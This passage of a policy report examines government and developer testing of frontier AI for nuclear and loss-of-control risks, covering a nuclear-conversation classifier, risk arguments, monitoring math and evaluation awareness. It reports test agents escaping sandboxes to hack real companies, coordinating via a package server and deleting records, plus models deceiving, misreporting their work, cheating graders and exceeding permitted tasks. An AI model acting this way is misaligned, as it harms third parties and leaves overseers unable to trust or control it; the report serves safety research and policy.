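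Detailed feedback can easily reveal a secret. Suppose a model gives three different values for the same quantity, and the expert marks the second one correct. Anyone who sees the marked transcript knows the value. Even a total score can reveal it. If two versions of a model differ on only one of 50 answers, and the score rises from 30 to 31, the new answer must be right. The developer would need the transcripts to work this out, so the transcripts also have to stay inside the secure environment.

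A developer that receives only a vague summary can still delay the model, add safeguards around the whole subject and ask for a retest. If NNSA keeps its questions and scale the same, the developer can also see whether its models are getting more dangerous. But it can't identify the dangerous answer, trace it to particular training documents and remove them. It also can't run the test itself on the next version or dispute the expert's scoring. A company that knows only that its model gave dangerous answers about weapon design may also block harmless questions from nuclear engineering students.

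Giving some of the developer's staff security clearances would solve part of the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI has researchers with clearances, who agreed to review how the national laboratories use its models. A cleared employee could read the full results of a test and judge how serious they were, but couldn't pass the details on to uncleared colleagues who train the model.

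Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found in the pilot. It told Axios it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

### The nuclear classifier

The most useful public product of this work is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic built it from a list of signs that distinguish the two, which NNSA provided after a year of red-teaming. Anthropic says NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it.

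NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real material because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

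The figures that Anthropic published in August 2025 were a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The classifier therefore passed 5.2% of the harmful conversations as harmless, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out. The three figures also reveal the make-up of the test set. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

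$$0.948h + 1.00(1-h) = 0.962$$

which gives $h \approx 0.73$. With 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of them. Only about 81 would have been harmless. Zero errors in 81 attempts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

That uncertainty matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

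The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic started using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic reports that a second system, which summarizes flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for real use.

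A classifier also differs from a test because it flags people who seem to want a weapon, whereas a test is supposed to show how much the model could help them. Because NNSA had to leave out any warning sign that would itself reveal a secret, the classifier may be weakest on the most sensitive knowledge. For example, it might miss a question about an obscure technical detail if the importance of that detail is classified.

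### Other developers and the national laboratories

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. There is much less public evidence that other companies test their models for nuclear knowledge.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the group that the company measures at every major release and into a "research category". OpenAI reasoned that the crucial knowledge is classified, that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous nuclear questions. The physical obstacles are a good reason to worry less about nuclear weapons, but the secrecy only explains why OpenAI can't measure these capabilities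 itself.

The same gap appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California's law and to summarize its safety framework under the EU code. The document has three risk tiers for CBRN but describes the upper two in terms of biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological risks, the company promises more research and discussions with national security officials. A framework can therefore cover "CBRN" without setting a level of nuclear capability at which the developer must act.

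Similarly, the catastrophic risk section of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has thresholds and tests for chemical and biological weapons, but none for nuclear or radiological ones. NNSA may have tested the model in secret, but readers can't tell from the card.

The US government now has more ways to run such tests. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, according to NIST. The agreements allow tests of nuclear knowledge but don't show that anyone has run one. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It is the first cloud with agency-wide approval to process this kind of data, according to an NNSA spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency presented it as a tool for its own scientific work,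 though a similar system could hold models for testing. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said that the government could no longer keep up with industry if it took five to seven years to buy technology. Slow purchasing would also be a problem for a classified test system, since developers release new models every few months.

Two of the national laboratories' other projects with AI companies are easy to confuse with weapons testing, but neither measures what a model knows about building a bomb. OpenAI's 2025 partnership gave about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models, partly for work on nuclear security. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has helped build a platform where energy companies can find weaknesses in AI models by attacking them. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, the platform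 measures how easily someone can manipulate a model or make it leak information.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon, such as a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use suitable materials, and the basic idea is public. Most of the relevant knowledge falls outside Restricted Data because it concerns neither atomic weapons nor special nuclear material. A developer can therefore hire radiation specialists, write its own questions and publish much of its testing method without waiting for NNSA.

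But a high score on a radiological knowledge test is weaker evidence of danger, because the main obstacle to an attack is getting enough material without being caught or badly irradiated. A useful test would therefore give more weight to whether a model can help someone acquire material and avoid detection than to questions about radiation physics.

The radiological uplift that Amazon found was in written plans. Nobody in the study had to obtain a radioactive source, so the increase in the chance of an attack could be much smaller than the improvement in the plans.

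Obtaining material is also an obstacle to building nuclear weapons, and a harder one to overcome. Perfect design instructions would be of little use to a lone attacker without plutonium or enriched uranium. They would be more useful to a state that already had some, although *Anthropic Has a Plan* argues that North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot. Tests of a model's nuclear knowledge should therefore assume the attacker is a well-funded team, rather than the novices used in most biology trials.

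A dirty bomb might kill few people but still contaminate a city centre, at a cost that could exceed the $1 billion threshold in several US laws and bills. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore create a radiological risk that counts as catastrophic in law but falls below the framework's threshold.

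### Expertise and outside scrutiny

The case for government testing is strong for nuclear weapons. A physicist without a security clearance might dismiss a correct answer as nonsense, or be alarmed by one that weapons designers know is useless. NNSA's experts can tell correct answers from useless ones, and can also recognize when a model has combined public facts into something secret, which a developer's staff could easily miss.

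The loss of scrutiny is serious, though. Nobody without a clearance could criticize a secret nuclear test the way the outside review of Mythos 5.1 criticized Anthropic's biology testing. If NNSA's questions were too easy, or its testers gave up too soon, the developer would receive a reassuring summary and could not tell that it was wrong. An overcautious agency could also hold back a harmless model, and the developer would struggle to prove the mistake.

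NNSA could publish more without revealing any secrets. It could state which version of a model it tested, whether the safeguards were off, how many experts took part, how long they spent and what tools the model had. It could also say whether it set the pass mark in advance. A second cleared team, perhaps from a different national laboratory, could repeat part of the test and report whether it agreed. Outsiders could then judge the effort that went into a test, although they would still have to take the answers on trust.

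Secrecy also leaves a developer with very few possible testers. A company that loses a biology contractor can hire another, but one in a dispute with the government may have nobody left who can lawfully score its nuclear test. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. NNSA responded that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by October the company was asking a full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on that designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

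## Testing for loss of control and other existential risks

Testers can check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against correct answers, though few people are allowed to see those. They can't check predictions about loss of control in the same way, because no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control. They also can't stage a loss of control, because nobody could undo a test that went badly, and they can't stage an extinction for the same reason.

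Testers look for the abilities and tendencies a model would need to cause a disaster by escaping human control. Capability tests measure whether it can do what escape would require, such as working for a long time without help, copying itself to other computers or carrying out AI research. Tendency tests measure whether it deceives its users, goes beyond the tasks they authorized or sabotages their work.

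These tests don't cover every route to extinction. Tests of biological uplift are more relevant to an engineered pandemic started on purpose. No test of a single model could reveal a gradual loss of control, because that would depend on how much work people chose to hand over to AI.

### From test results to a claim of low risk

A developer can give three reasons for thinking that its model won't cause a disaster: the model cannot do it, it would not try, or people would stop it. Any of these would be enough if it were certain. Since none is, developers combine them:

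$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{can}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{can and tries})$$

Suppose a developer puts these probabilities at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 0.002, or 1 in 500. But the second and third estimates must be for a model capable of causing a disaster, and such a model would probably also be better at passing tests of its behaviour and avoiding monitors. If the right figures for that model are 0.3 and 0.5, the chance is 0.03, which is 15 times as high. A developer that bases its estimates on the behaviour of weaker models could easily underestimate the risk in this way.

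Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a longer version of the argument in eight claims. It covers two models as they stood on July 15: Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, including sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code or training data to help future models, copying itself out of the company, and interfering with government decisions.

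The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has not seen its models secretly pursue goals of their own, and it treats this as a sign that they don't. That inference works only if the models could not have hidden such behavior. Tests of how well a model can hide its behavior therefore affect how much to trust nearly all the other evidence.

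### Whether the model could do it

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures long autonomous work with a figure called the time horizon. Its researchers give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each one takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time an expert needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 16 hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would complete 80% of four-hour tasks but 20% of 64-hour tasks. A plan of ten independent four-hour tasks that all had to succeed at the first attempt would work about 11% of the time. A model that could retry without anyone noticing would do much better.

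One of the method's main developers warned in a January 2026 note for METR that people often misread the figure. A 16-hour horizon describes how much human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work alone. The note put the growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

A long time horizon weakens the argument that a model would lose track partway through a complicated plan. A short one supports that argument, provided that the testers gave the model good tools and it was really trying. Scores can also be too high because models may have seen the solutions in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, one of the collections METR draws on, have public solutions. Models also cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report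 (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, states that at least 16% of successes on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Cheating inflates the measure of a model's capability, and it is also a bad result when testing the model's tendencies.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cost is an obvious obstacle, because measuring a model with a time horizon of a month requires finding tasks that take experts longer than a month and working out how long they take.

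To test for self-replication, researchers put a model in a simulated network with stand-ins for its weights and the outside computers it would need. They count how many of the necessary stages it completes, from getting access to computing power to keeping a copy running. Failure at an early stage is decent evidence that the model couldn't yet survive on its own. Success is harder to interpret because a real company's defences may be stronger or weaker than the simulated ones. Models have already reached real outside systems during tests, so a developer can't assume that its defences would hold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed the companies as well as the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study, which examined the risk of AI agents running without the company's knowledge or permission, known as a rogue deployment.

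Automating AI research could speed up progress so much that people have too little time to find a model's faults, and it could put models in charge of the research meant to keep them safe. Testers can give a model a research problem and a fixed amount of computing power, then compare its result with an expert's. But much of the recent evidence comes from inside the companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, which Anthropic based on ratings by its own models.

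If those tasks used to take up 26% of working time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, all else being equal. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. Some of that increase could come from AI help with tasks that people still lead, or from more staff and computing power. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

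Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the safety documentation, reports that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model OpenAI has released to do so.

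To test how well a model can hide harmful actions, researchers give it an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completes both without a monitor noticing. SHADE-Arena is one such test, and Mowshowitz discusses an early 2026 model's results on it in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When earlier Claude models could reason at length, they tended to reveal the side task in their reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this, though it did worse than its predecessors in the other two conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower scores reflected its real ability. Mowshowitz is more suspicious, because a model trying to conceal its abilities would have a reason to fail.

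### Whether it would try

Tests of a model's tendencies put it in a situation where misbehaving would be useful. To test honesty, researchers give it a task with an obstacle and compare its report with the record of what it did. To test whether it stays within its authority, they give it a task that it can't finish without permission it doesn't have, and see whether it stops to ask. Sabotage tests give it a chance to quietly damage research or code. Each test measures the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

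A single clear case proves that a model can behave this way, and a high rate predicts trouble in similar work. Finding no cases proves much less because, as with the nuclear classifier's false positives, zero failures in $n$ independent runs still allow a true rate of up to about $3/n$. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Even if a check of that size finds nothing, the true rate could be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 cases a day across a million daily tasks.

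The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that behaved well in every test could still behave badly in a situation the testers had not thought of. A model with harmful aims also would not have to act on them often. One that misbehaved once in 100,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models can time rare harmful actions, but it did not get the best performance out of Opus 4.6, so it was less confident in the result.

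Researchers can check whether the tests work by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the tests catch it. They call these models "model organisms", after the easily studied species, such as fruit flies, that biologists use. If the tests miss a deliberate fault, passing them is weak evidence that an ordinary model has no faults. Catching the fault is encouraging, but one that arises on its own in training may be subtler. Anthropic used this kind of experiment to support its August argument, but said that the Hugging Face break-in had made it less confident.

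### Whether people would stop it

Developers test their monitoring by planting examples of bad behaviour among normal ones and counting how many the monitors catch. Anthropic's argument has several steps. A misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts, some of them would happen where the company is watching, the company would notice at least one, and it would then act in time. If a share $c$ of the model's activity is under monitoring, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of the bad actions it covers, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ independent attempts is

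$$1 - (1 - cd)^k$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $d = 0.5$, the company would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of five attempts, but only a 40% chance of catching any given attempt. The argument is therefore much weaker for irreversible actions that a model needs to take only once. It also fails if all the attempts are of one kind that the monitor cannot detect.

Monitoring also has to be fast. OpenAI has introduced software meant to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. That may be soon enough to stop an agent partway through a long project, but an agent can copy a file or send a message in seconds.

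The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched past transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into real systems during tests. The first search missed a set of transcripts that included a January incident, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search was impressive, but it came months after the incident. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

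### METR's review of the argument

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first full argument of this kind, as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions was very low, but not fully negligible. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its card for Mythos 5, changing "low" to "very low" in one description of the risk. In August, Anthropic called the risk low.

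METR assessed the August claim in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that the company withheld from the public version, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

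METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited ("cannot"). It put much less weight on the training meant to make the models behave well ("would not") or on Anthropic's safeguards ("would be stopped").

Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is compatible with their best guess, because a model that hasn't been adequately tested may well cause no harm. The lack of harm would be only weak evidence that the model was aligned.

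After reading the withheld examples, METR's reviewers became more pessimistic about one of the premises because they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, and still can't check whether METR read the examples correctly. The same problem would arise under a law that required developers to publish their safety arguments but let them decide which evidence to leave out.

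METR's conclusion also goes out of date quickly. An argument that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model, unless the evidence for its other premises improves at the same time. By December, Anthropic had released several models newer than the ones the review covered.

Greater access did not make the evidence public. Anthropic provided internal data and interviews with staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would help other developers go faster too, and so increase the risk that METR was worried about. This is a serious reason for secrecy, though secrecy also serves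 Anthropic's commercial interest.

### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model release because of its own tests of the model's tendencies. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but said on September 28 that the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

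Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in the new model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was better at finishing difficult jobs instead of giving up early, a fault OpenAI calls model laziness, but it sometimes kept going by using outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Training a model to overcome obstacles can easily teach it to bypass deliberate restrictions too.

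OpenAI gave up a planned launch on the eve of its developer conference, and on the day Anthropic released a rival model, so its tests evidently had some influence on the decision. They also detected a real decline from one model to the next. But the faults were fairly visible, and testers could find them by comparing the model's reports with its actions. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the same tests would catch a model that hid its behaviour well. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could have lowered it.

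OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. It performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI seems to have treated this as acceptable. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more capable model mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

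### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it recognizes a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate $b$ in the rest. The testers will observe a rate of

$$(1 - r)\,b$$

If a model behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognizes and misbehaves in 10% of the others, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of runs. They could correct for this if they knew what share of tests the model recognizes, but that is hard to measure. The simplest method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

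The problem of models recognizing tests is growing at both leading US companies. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, a rise like the one in Anthropic's November models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. In March, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument about Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might be weakening the company's alignment assessment. In its August report, Anthropic lists among the limits of its own argument the possibility that awareness is more common than it believes.

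A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the incidents that Anthropic searched for, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but it was connected to the internet. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. Testers can copy the files, tools and untidy instructions of real work, or rerun tasks that users actually gave the model. This helps, but a more capable model may notice smaller differences from real use. The most dangerous situations are also the hardest to make believable, because few real users give a model control of something like a power station.

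Researchers can also search the model's internal activity for patterns associated with recognizing a test, suppress those patterns and run the test again. If the model then behaves much worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognizing the test. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is some reassurance, although the researchers may have found only some of the patterns the model uses to recognize tests.

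Monitoring a model in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring the full record of what its most advanced models do during development and internal use, including their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. But monitoring provides evidence only after the model is in use, and it relies on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report adds that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading quite a lot during training. A model whose reasoning affects its grade may learn to write reasoning that looks good.

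### Whether to require these tests now

Supporters of a mandate argue that governments need test results before models become dangerous. METR's reassurance depends on models having limited capabilities, and those capabilities are growing quickly. If legislators wait for a model that clearly could escape control, they will have no earlier results to compare it with and little time to write a law. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would have the government test for existential risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he publicly called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block model releases.

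Companies can also change their voluntary commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that its current policy drops an earlier promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may well need flexibility while the science is changing, but outsiders can't rely on a promise the company can rewrite.

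Opponents argue that the methods are too immature to be legally required. METR and Anthropic researchers are both significantly uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on faster AI research, even with access to internal data. In May METR found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, so even a developer that takes the exercise seriously can get the argument wrong. A legal pass mark might block a harmless model because a test scenario was badly designed. It might also reward developers for training models to do well on the official test, making the test less informative every year.

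Some researchers also think the danger is smaller than it once seemed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. If they are right, a strict test before each release matters less. But people can learn only from mistakes they notice, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would ensure that mistakes were noticed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, fears there won't be enough time for this trial and error.

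The immaturity of the tests is a strong reason not to set a fixed pass mark, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to run the tests, give outside reviewers the full results and explain any decline from the previous model. A comparison with the previous model was enough for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. These requirements would also produce the records that researchers need to improve the tests, though they would not by themselves stop a developer from releasing a model with bad results.

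Release may be the wrong time to test. A company's staff use a new model before the public does, often giving it access to the company's code and computing systems. OpenAI acknowledges that a misaligned model could do harm during internal development as well as after release, and it now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. In June METR argued that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public launch. A law that applied only at release would not have covered Anthropic's Model 2 in July, when the company was using it but had not released it.

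## Building a secure environment for dangerous tests

Testing a dangerous model can cause serious harm, especially with the safeguards off. A secure environment must keep the model from acting on the outside world (containment), keep thieves from copying its weights (weight security), and keep hazardous questions and answers from spreading (confidentiality).

A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and the test site lets at most 10 gigabytes a day leave its network. A thief who broke in would need 100 days to copy the weights out, giving the guards a good chance of noticing. But a 2,000-word protocol for growing a pathogen takes up only about 12 kilobytes, so it would get out in an instant, as would the short commands an agent needs to break into someone else's server.

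The aims can also conflict. Outside testers can send their questions to the developer's servers, which keeps the weights in place but lets the developer read the questions. Sending the weights to the testers instead keeps the questions private but creates a second copy to steal. Good containment requires a detailed record of what the model did, but in a biology test that record is a collection of hazardous answers.

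### Three failures of containment

Within ten days in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that models had acted on real computer systems during tests of hacking skills. The incidents provide strong evidence about containment but little about theft of weights or leaks of hazardous knowledge.

OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. Agents on separate tasks weren't supposed to communicate, but they could all install software from a shared package server that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used this server to leave each other messages and to get online.

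The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents already had the right answer. Many kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

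The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

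OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the package server. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it, but the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, and connected the two on July 20.

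OpenAI has since removed the package server from that environment, barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet even indirectly, and added a second layer of network controls. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but it made this judgement with hindsight, and the next failure may look different.

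OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, meant to seal them off from the internet. A misunderstanding left the machines online, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

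Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed anything.

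Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It revised that view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The research model had stopped on its own once it realized its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models until testers accepted new security rules.

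UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But AISI had deliberately left internet access on, to match what a human attacker would have, so the agents were not isolated from the public. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

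In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI ended all runs within an hour of a security alert on July 28, but the unauthorized activity had begun on July 25. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work.

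Impossible tasks were a factor at all three organizations. Some of Anthropic's models looked for real targets because they couldn't reach the fictional ones, and AISI worded some prompts so that the agent believed there was no legitimate solution. Checking that a task can be solved is therefore a safety measure as well as good test design. This check isn't enough by itself, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

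### Where the model runs

AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Its ability to do so depends largely on where the model runs.

The simplest place to run the tests is the developer's own site, because the weights are already there and the people who know the model best are nearby. But the company can read outside testers' questions, and a model that escapes is already close to valuable systems. Anthropic reduces the second risk by running its cyber tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

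A government facility suits questions the developer isn't allowed to see, such as those about nuclear weapons, and it gives officials control of the records. The test-bed proposed for the US National Security Agency would be one example. However, the developer has to trust a facility it doesn't run, governments buy hardware slowly, and AISI's incident shows that government testers can misjudge risks too.

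In a shared enclave, the developer loads encrypted weights and the testers load encrypted questions onto the same sealed machines. The hardware is supposed to stop each side from reading the other's material, so an enclave could protect both the weights and the questions. However, an enclave is hard to build for a model that needs many machines at once, and it divides responsibility. A misunderstanding between two companies left Anthropic's tests online, so a shared site should have one named person who confirms that it is sealed.

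### Cutting the network

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which means no connection to any outside network. The rule is easy to understand, and an inspector can check it. But an agent behind an air gap can't use a model that runs on the developer's servers or download the software that many tasks need.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's rules for outside cyber testers. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the model, and testers keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Before the test, they can copy in any software the task needs. Copying it in takes longer than using a live link to a package server, but it closes the route that OpenAI's agents used.

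Anthropic also wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, partly by having the model itself try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. A failed attempt is only moderately reassuring, because the model may not have tried its hardest. Testers should use the prompt to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than to tell it that it has no access, because that claim could turn out to be false.

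Two barriers can be much safer than one. If each fails in one run in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run in a million. But if there is a way around both through a package server, the second barrier adds no protection.

### Guarding the weights

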